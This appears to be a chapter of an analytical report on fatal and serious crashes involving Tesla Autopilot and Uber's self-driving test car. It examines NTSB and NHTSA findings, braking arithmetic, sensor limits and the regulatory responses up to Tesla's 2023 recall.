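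The NTSB was less satisfied with how those warnings had worked on this trip. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Touching the wheel stopped the warnings, although a driver can do that without watching the road. The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation." It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system on roads it was not meant for.

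The type of road matters most for crossing traffic. Tesla's manual described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as being for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. US-27A has side roads and private driveways, yet the car's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. The software had classed the previous road on the trip as "non-preferred" because it had no center divider. A divider separates oncoming traffic, but a truck can still turn across the road through a gap in it. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB's board, pointed out that US-27A "is arguably a highway," so the manual didn't clearly rule it out either.

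The NTSB noted that the car already had the GPS and map data to identify the type of road it was on. It therefore recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA find a way to verify that they do. It also asked for a better way to detect whether the driver is paying attention, an issue that was still unresolved when Tesla recalled Autopilot in 2023.

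The two agencies mostly answered different questions. NHTSA was right that Tesla's emergency braking was as good as its competitors'. But emergency braking is a backup for a driver who is steering and watching the road. With Autopilot on, the driver has less to do and is more likely to look away, so the same gap in braking is more dangerous. The NTSB took this into account, and its conclusion seems the better guide to what Tesla should have changed.

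### What Tesla changed

Tesla updated Autopilot's software in September 2016. After the update, a driver on preferred roads going faster than 45 mph with no vehicle ahead got the first hands-off warning after two minutes. A driver who needed repeated warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until the car restarted.

The update also allowed the car to brake on radar data alone. In a post reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Tesla said the main problem was false alarms. The concave bottom of a soda can reflects radar so strongly that it can look like a large obstacle, and a sign above a rising road can appear to be in the car's path. The new software compared successive radar snapshots, taken every tenth of a second, to separate real objects from stray reflections. It also used a list of places where several Teslas had driven safely past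 a fixed object, such as a sign or a bridge, so later cars would not brake there. Braking would start gently and reach full force only when the system was about 99.99 percent certain of a collision.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that these changes would probably have prevented the Williston crash (Fowler, 2016, *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*). He also predicted that they would cut the accident rate of Tesla cars by more than half.

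### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

At 6:17 a.m., a Model 3 was traveling south on US 441, where the speed limit is 55 mph. A truck came out of a farm's private driveway on the right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and began to cross at about 11 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car hit the trailer at 69 mph and went under it. The crash sheared off the roof and killed the driver, Jeremy Banner. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reported a speed of about 68 mph from preliminary data and called the crash "strikingly similar" to the one in 2016.

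Banner had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact. According to a longer text of the NTSB's report in the AI Incident Database (2020), the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds and gave no warning. An attentive driver would have seen the truck in time, and the NTSB again blamed overreliance on automation. The evidence of overreliance is weaker than at Williston, where the driver had kept his hands off the wheel for most of 37 minutes. Tesla said, according to Courthouse News, that Banner had not used Autopilot earlier in the drive.

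The car was also a newer design. Tesla had replaced Mobileye's camera system with its own, and the radar software had changed since Williston, but these changes did not prevent a second crash.

Braking for crossing traffic is hard, as some rough arithmetic shows. The car struck the trailer just behind its middle. If that point was about 45 feet behind the front of the truck, as at Williston, the truck had entered the car's lane less than three seconds earlier. The car covered about 87 meters in that time, and stopping from 69 mph under hard braking takes about 68. To stop in time, software that waited until the truck was in the lane would have had about 0.6 seconds to detect it, rule out a false alarm and apply the brakes. To gain more time, it would have had to predict, while the truck was still on the driveway, that the truck would run the stop sign. Such predictions could easily produce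 false alarms on this road, which has about 34 intersections and private driveways in five miles, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). But the car did not brake at all, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) describes testimony from a lawsuit by Banner's family, in which several Tesla engineers said the company had made no changes between the two crashes to account for crossing traffic. One of them, Chris Payne, said that Autopilot was not designed to detect such traffic, even though the company knew that drivers might meet it. The 2016 radar update may well have improved braking for obstacles in general, but the testimony is harder to reconcile with Musk's suggestion that the update would have dealt with a crossing trailer.

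The new warnings could not have helped either, because the driver crashed ten seconds after switching the system on, well within the two-minute limit. A camera that tracked his eyes might have detected that he was looking away, but there would have been only a few seconds to get his attention back.

Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads was the change most likely to have mattered, but Tesla did not make it. Banner would then have had to steer the car himself. He might still have hit the truck, since emergency braking would have been no better at detecting it, but he would have had more reason to look ahead. A restriction would also deprive drivers of help with steering and following distance on roads where those functions may prevent other crashes. The NTSB still considered it necessary, and this time it listed Tesla's failure to limit the system as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's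 failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

Tesla argued that it had told drivers about the system's limits. Before using Autosteer for the first time, Banner had to accept a message that it was designed for highways with a center divider and "no cross-traffic." A trial judge nevertheless allowed his family to seek punitive damages, partly because Tesla knew of the risk and had not restricted the system. In *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025), the Florida District Court of Appeal reversed that decision, describing the features as "state-of-the-art" and noting Tesla's repeated warnings. But punitive damages in Florida require negligence comparable to manslaughter, so the court did not decide whether the design was defective or negligent in the ordinary sense. No jury decided that either, because Tesla reached a confidential settlement, according to Claims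 Journal (2025).

### Highway miles and crossing traffic

After the Williston crash, Tesla compared one death in 130 million Autopilot miles with one per 94 million miles for all US vehicles. According to DW, the company presented this as a better safety record than the human average. One death is too few to support that claim. At the US rate Tesla used, 130 million miles would produce an average of about 1.4 deaths, and a fleet with that rate would have one death or none about 60 percent of the time. The comparison also set recent Teslas, on roads where drivers chose to use Autopilot, against vehicles of every age on every kind of road.

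NHTSA also reported that the rate of crashes that set off airbags fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. But that rate covered all the miles the cars drove, whether Autopilot was on or off, so it cannot isolate Autopilot's effect.

By the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla was citing more than a billion Autopilot miles. That total reduces the small-sample problem but still provides little evidence of how the cars respond to crossing traffic, because limited-access highways have no crossing traffic and miles driven on them can't test that response.

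Even on roads where trucks can cross, miles driven behind another vehicle may not test whether Autopilot detects a crossing truck. The vehicle ahead usually reaches the truck first and brakes, so the car behind has to respond to the rear of a slowing vehicle, which is the situation its camera and radar were designed for. At Williston, the car had detected no vehicle ahead in the 95 seconds before the crash.

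The mileage also includes the occasions when the driver prevented a crash. As an invented example, if 5 percent of the 130 million miles were on roads with crossing traffic and no vehicle ahead, and a truck pulled out dangerously once in every million miles on such roads, there would have been six or seven encounters. If Autopilot failed every time and the driver braked in time in all but one, the record would still be one death in 130 million miles.

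The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and the miles driven with such systems switched on. This would make the totals easier to compare, but it would not show how often a truck had crossed in front of a car or whether the driver or the system had braked. In its 2016 post, Tesla described cars silently comparing when the radar software would have braked with what the driver did, to find false alarms. The same comparison could have found cases where a driver braked for a crossing truck and the software would not have.

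Track testing can be a much more direct way to answer the question. In a series of runs with a dummy vehicle, NHTSA found that neither the Tesla nor the Mercedes responded effectively to crossing traffic. The 2011 project had found the same weakness in earlier systems four years before Tesla released Autopilot.

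## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, and it tracked her until the impact. In the Williston crash, by contrast, the data contained no sign that the Tesla had registered the trailer. The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 that the company had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber designed the system for Level 4, but a safety driver, whom the company called an operator, sat behind the wheel. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) says the crash is believed to be the first in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian.

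Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, which had street lighting and a 45 mph limit. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs on the median directed people to use it, although a decorative brick path across the median looked like a place to walk. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, and her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgment. But people often cross roads this way. NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted in a statement attached to the agency's report that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent between intersections.

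### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's logs recorded each change in how the software classified Herzberg and in the path it predicted for her. The NTSB built this timeline from those logs.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still |
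| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet away and walking from the median toward the right-hand lane, where the car was. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later at about 330 feet, close to the limit of its range. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane, either by remaining where she was or by traveling up the road in the next lane.

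Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The software labeled her "other," treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, so the plan would have moved the car toward where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had located her fully in the car's path, determined that the car could no longer steer around her, and classified the situation as an emergency.

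The software then held off braking for one second. When that delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour during the approach, mainly for a planned right turn at the next intersection.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

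The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the factual papers behind the final report, traces the wrong forecasts partly to a rule that erased an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. In the timeline, the software gave the pedestrian a new label at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, and each time it predicted that she would stay still. It predicted movement only after the new label had lasted a little longer. Even then, it had so little history that it probably relied mainly on the goal assigned to the label, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along the lane.

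The discarded history was enough to predict the crossing. Going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, Herzberg walked about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds, or a little over 5 feet per second. Between the lidar's first two labels, at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds, she moved about 5 feet closer to the car's lane. Even without classifying her, the software could have extended that movement in a straight line and predicted that she would enter the lane about three seconds later, just before the car arrived.

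The NTSB does not say why Uber's engineers designed the software to drop the history. One possible reason is that a new label can mean that the tracker has jumped from one object to another, for example from a cyclist to the parked van behind her. A speed carried over from the cyclist would then make the van appear to move. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, so the problem was apparently manageable. (A lost track also played a part in the Cruise crash of 2023.)

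The software made things worse by assuming that "other" objects stay still and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path. That assumption works for a traffic cone, but "other" meant that the software could not identify the object. This is a reason to consider more possible paths for the object, yet the software considered only the possibility that it would stay still.

Uber's treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks is the best-known of these choices, and reports have sometimes overstated it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* stated that the system could not label anything a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report suggests the same, but the report's fuller explanation is that the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere and did not assign them the goal of crossing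 the road. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, as long as it kept labeling the person a pedestrian. A steady, correct label might therefore have been enough, but the system never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. A person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a cyclist, which may have contributed.

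The three rules caused harm in combination. The changing labels would have mattered much less if the software had kept her tracking history, and losing that history would have mattered less if the software had allowed for an unknown object to move.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber limited how hard its software could brake, to 7 meters per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 meters per second cubed. At 44.6 mph, a car covers 19.9 meters per second. Under these limits:

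- The braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car travels 25.6 meters in that time and slows to 15.0 meters per second.
- Stopping from there takes 15.0² / (2 × 7), or about 16 meters.

The total is about 42 meters, which the car would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so it had to start braking about that long before the impact to stop short of Herzberg. At that moment the software had labeled her a bicycle and predicted that she would ride along in the next lane.

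The car did not strictly need to stop completely, because slowing down would also have given Herzberg time to walk clear. But the calculation shows how much the gradual build-up of braking lengthened the stopping distance. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 meters per second cubed, which would cut the stopping distance to about 32 meters.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian, based on its recorded speeds. Braking could still have made the impact less severe, but three of Uber's choices prevented that.

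Uber's system used a one-second delay, which the company called action suppression, to guard against false alarms. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take more braking than the system's limits allowed. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the operator when the delay began, but according to the final report, it gave no alert then.

Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard just to make a crash less severe. After the one-second delay, it would brake up to the limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Read literally, these rules meant that the car would almost never brake hard in a real emergency. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and after the delay the car was nearly 20 meters closer. It could then brake hard only if the danger had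 eased during the delay, for example because the pedestrian had stepped back.

Some rough arithmetic shows how the delay and the limits worked together. Suppose Uber had allowed braking to soften a crash:

- Without the delay but with the limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 32 to 35 mph, because the braking would have had little time to build up.
- With the delay but without the limits, it would have hit her at about 36 mph.
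- Without either, it could have come close to stopping. Police tests found that the car could slow at about 9 meters per second squared on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 meters. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so a slow impact is more likely than a clean stop.

The third choice was to switch off City Safety, Volvo's own emergency braking system, whenever Uber's system was driving. City Safety came with the XC90. It warns the driver about vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and brakes if the driver does not respond. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for switching it off: their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo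 on which system would take priority.

The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system that is still under development and produces false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake solely to make a crash less harmful, and to removing Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions. These choices left the car almost entirely dependent on the operator in an emergency.

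### Two simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variants of Herzberg's movements with different walking speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variants, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

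The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that City Safety recognized Herzberg as soon as she was fully within their range, at 50 meters. It therefore assumed that she was labeled correctly, the step that had failed in Uber's system. It also assumed that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety's stated limits were a top speed of 43 mph and a speed reduction of up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, so the simulated car performed at or slightly beyond them.

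Volvo also had an obvious interest in the result, so a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, is more convincing. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course, at the speed of the Tempe crash, toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together, the two results make it likely that City Safety would have made the crash much less severe, and quite possible that it would have prevented it.

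Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the newer version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, about twice the time it needed.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Uber's engineers had studied the crash by then, so the scene was no longer new to them. A rerun of a single recording cannot show how the car would respond to a person with a shopping cart, or even to Herzberg walking at a different speed. The new version also contained other changes, and the result does not show which change mattered or how often the new software would brake needlessly. Uber said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs much less distance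 to stop and has more time to interpret a scene.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had put the phone at the bottom of the center console, and she looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events. But the tablet's data showed that she had last touched it about 19 minutes before the crash.

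An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much farther than the car's video suggests, in which Herzberg seems to appear out of the dark about two seconds before impact. When the police reenacted the crossing, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though this is a best case because the officer knew what to look for. The NTSB also allowed for a bend in the road, which might have kept a driver from looking toward Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking. This estimate seems cautious because it appears to set aside 2.1 seconds for the stop itself. A hard stop takes only about 21 meters, so a driver could have started braking just over one second before the car would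 otherwise have hit her.

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking easier and that the change let it run more cars. The operator in the crash began working alone on October 25, 2017. The change removed a colleague who could also have watched the road and would have noticed the operator using a phone.

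Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The recordings they did check between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber fired nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

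According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also did a safety manager's job but had no experience in managing safety. Uber applied its drug-testing policy for operators unevenly and never tested the operator in the crash, even afterward.

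The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against overreliance on automation, all of which the NTSB attributed to an "inadequate safety culture." The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight. The state did not require companies to apply for permission to test cars with an operator inside, and its committee for overseeing self-driving vehicles had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt put more emphasis on Uber. The workplace-safety magazine ISHN quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

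The operator was the last person who could have prevented the crash, which is why the NTSB listed her first. But Uber had designed its system to leave nearly every emergency to her, and according to the same report, people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. The contributing factors are therefore a better guide to what a testing company should change. Uber changed most of them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

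### What 50,000 trips around the loop had tested

By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That is 0.2 percent of the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation. Average human drivers would cover the same distance without a death 99.4 percent of the time, so Uber's record without a death before March 18 was almost no evidence about the cars' risk of a fatal crash.

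The death itself is stronger evidence, though still limited. At the death rate for human drivers, the chance of a death in 560,000 miles is about 0.6 percent. That counts only this route, and Uber also tested elsewhere, but even if its cars had driven five times as far in total, the chance would be about 3 percent. Many companies were testing, and one of them was bound to have the first death, so the crash suggests but does not prove that Uber's car and operator together were more dangerous than an average driver.

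Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so those 50,000 trips must have included many encounters with people crossing away from a crosswalk. The number of trips does not show how those encounters ended. The software may have kept a steady pedestrian label and slowed down, the operator may have taken over, or the pedestrian may have waited. Only the first outcome is evidence that the software could handle the situation.

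Uber's logs recorded the labels that the system gave to objects. After taking over, an operator could also press a button on the tablet to mark the event as "Critical," meaning potentially hazardous, or as "Autonomy," which usually meant that the system had behaved oddly. Searching the logs for objects whose labels kept changing as they crossed the road might have revealed the fault before anyone was hurt.

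Uber's earlier crash record contained no warning of the Tempe crash. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind and 8 times from the side. In two more, a pedestrian vandalized a stopped car. The test car struck something in only two cases, once hitting a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane and once hitting a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

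Cars that brake unexpectedly tend to get hit from behind, so other drivers may not have been the main problem, even though this record makes it look that way. The NTSB did not examine whether unexpected braking contributed to these crashes. If it did, engineers would have had a reason to suppress braking, and the record contained nothing about pedestrians in the car's path to weigh against that reason.

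Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, thought the record was much worse. On March 13, five days before the crash, he emailed the head of the self-driving division and six other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* quotes him as writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. According to Smart Cities Dive, he wrote that they were "hitting things every 15,000 miles" and that operators had to take over every one to three miles. He also complained that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one where a car drove on the sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) adds that he reported accidents "nearly every other day" and asked Uber to bring back the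 second operator.

Miller's accident rate is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's list, which works out to about one incident every 15 days. He may have included minor damage or accidents that happened while a person was driving. When the email became public in December 2018, Uber did not address his figures and told The Information that it was focused on returning to the road safely, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. If his takeover rate applied to the Tempe route, operators took over roughly 4 to 11 times per lap. The 560,000 miles would then be very weak evidence of how the software would have performed alone.

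Uber had anticipated jaywalkers mainly as a problem for its operators to handle. On its closed course, trainees practiced with motorized dummies representing pedestrians, including jaywalkers. The software they would supervise assigned no goal to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber could have tested the software with similar dummies, as Thatcham later tested the Volvo with one. After the crash, Uber's internal review recommended that its cars consistently pass track and offline tests before going on the road.

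The uneventful miles probably also made the operator less attentive. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, or about 820 miles, and people tend to relax when the automation they supervise usually performs well. Landsberg thought that Uber had relaxed too, and had dropped the second operator partly because "everything was going so well," though Uber gave only the practical reasons.

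The operator's longest look away from the road that night lasted 26.5 seconds. It occurred without incident about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue, during her first trip around the loop.

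## Driver assistance and vehicles stopped on the highway, 2018 to 2026

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights flashing. Its crew was responding to a crash on the other side of the freeway. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot was following a large SUV or pickup in the same lane. The vehicle ahead moved right to avoid the fire truck, but the Tesla stayed in the lane, sped up and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. No one was in the fire truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

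The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash. The Tesla was traveling at about 21 mph when the vehicle ahead changed lanes, 3 to 4 seconds before impact. The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph, so the car accelerated toward that speed once the lane seemed clear. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, but the automatic emergency braking did not activate.

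The software had much more time to react in this crash than at Delray Beach, where a system that waited for the truck to enter the lane would have had about 0.6 seconds. The Tesla traveled roughly 40 meters after the vehicle ahead pulled out, and a hard stop from 21 mph takes about 6 meters. Even if the software had needed two seconds to recognize the stopped truck, the car could have stopped well short of it.

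The driver had coffee and a bagel with him and never saw the truck. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. It did not detect them in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but at speeds below 25 mph the software waited ten minutes before warning him. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot, and his use of it in ways that Tesla warned against. It also blamed Autopilot's design for permitting the inattention and overreliance.

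### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

A stopped truck poses the same problem for radar as the crossing trailer at Williston. The car approaches the truck at the same speed as it approaches nearby signs and bridges, so the truck does not stand out from them as a vehicle moving along the road would.

The radar could still distinguish the truck if it measured direction precisely enough. But suppose it can only separate objects at least 2 degrees apart. At 100 meters, that is 3.5 meters, about the width of a lane, so the software cannot reliably determine whether the object is in the car's lane, beside it or above it. Designers therefore often discount radar returns from stationary objects unless the camera confirms them.

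"Stationary" has a narrow meaning here. Ford, for example, uses it for vehicles that the sensors have never recorded moving. When a car slows to a halt in front of the sensors, the software has a record of its movement and continues to treat it as a vehicle. It has no such record for a truck that parked 25 minutes earlier. A Tesla could therefore follow stop-and-go traffic competently for most of a commute and then accelerate into a parked fire truck.

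A stopped vehicle is harder to detect when the vehicle ahead hides it until changing lanes, a situation engineers call a cut-out. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing program, included cut-outs in a 2018 trial of driver assistance and found them challenging because the car has little time to detect the newly revealed vehicle. According to the NTSB, several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles.

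It is unclear which of these problems mattered most in Culver City because the Tesla's camera data were not available. Tesla told investigators that emergency braking still needed radar and camera to agree, which seems to conflict with its 2016 announcement that its cars would be able to brake on radar data alone. Perhaps the radar software never reached the very high certainty that such braking required.

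### Do flashing lights confuse the camera?

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether emergency lights, which are meant to make a vehicle easier to notice, make it harder for camera-based detectors to recognize. These detectors give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a threshold.

In the main experiment, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic with red and blue lights on its roof. The lights were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. The researchers ran the video through four widely used detectors. The detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off, but fluctuated when they were on, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. The effect also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras.

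In a test with a blue light, detection confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate that a light sensor measured from the lamp. Adding tracking software did not fill the gaps in detection. The effect depended heavily on the lamp. Across 14 flash patterns from two sets of lights, one detector was hardly affected by the blue set, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about a fifth of the frames with the red and blue set.

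When Feldman and colleagues filmed a car from five meters away as evening fell, one detector's lowest score dropped from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark. Flashing lights are therefore an unlikely explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened at 8:40 in the morning, but a more plausible factor in night crashes. The study cannot show that they caused any particular crash, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and did not test whether a moving car would brake. A car whose detector loses a fire truck for a fraction of a second might still have time to stop.

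NHTSA had already asked Tesla in October 2021 about software updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark. The agency later told the researchers that it knew some driver-assistance systems had not responded properly to flashing lights.

### Sixteen crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020, after reports of 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It later dropped one crash and added six, some of which involved trucks protecting road crews. NHTSA described these 16 crashes in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) and upgraded the investigation to a deeper one, EA22-002.

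All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Autopilot was meant for. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car travels about 230 meters in that time, nearly four times the distance it needs for a hard stop. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact, which left far too little time to react for a driver who wasn't already watching the road.

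Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking intervened in about half. In at least those cases, the car's systems had detected the obstacle, but too late to prevent the collision.

NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all of them had their hands on the wheel. Only two had received an attention alert in the last five minutes. Most of these drivers appeared to meet Tesla's monitoring requirement, which, as at Williston, was to keep a hand on the wheel.

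### The defect NHTSA found

The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes reported by August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed it, set aside 489 of them, mostly because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This group included the crashes at emergency scenes.
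- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on wet pavement.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering. The cruise control often stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

The first group was by far the deadliest, with 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. In 82 percent of the cases where they could check the driver's braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

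NHTSA treated the defect as what it called a mismatch between a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a driver-assistance system that was easy to switch on and would operate in many conditions, rather than as the late detection of obstacles. Because a Level 2 system relies on its driver to catch what it misses, NHTSA reasoned that foreseeable misuse by drivers does not excuse a design that lets their attention drift.

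In 2017, after the Williston crash, NHTSA had accepted Tesla's hands-on-wheel warnings as an adequate precaution. It now had evidence from hundreds of crashes and had compared Autopilot with other companies' systems, and it called Tesla "an industry outlier." When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched the automatic steering off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control.

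Tesla may have looked worse because its cars report crashes automatically, while most competitors rely mainly on customer complaints. NHTSA acknowledged the difference in reporting and said it had not relied on simple counts. It had also examined how each crash happened and whether it was avoidable, which partly addresses the problem. The finding that drivers had time to react does not depend on how many crashes other companies missed, but the claim that Tesla was an outlier depends more on the design comparison than on crash rates.

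Focusing on the driver was sensible for a regulator, since Tesla could change the warnings quickly and no company had solved the detection of stopped vehicles, but it did not make the cars any better at detecting them.

### The recall of December 2023

Tesla's recall 23V-838 covered just over 2 million cars, nearly every one the company had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The recall notice says that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes Tesla made in response.

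| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switched off the steering without realizing that cruise control was still on | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull instead of two and switches off both functions together |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they switched it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
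| Drivers lost attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on the cabin camera |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

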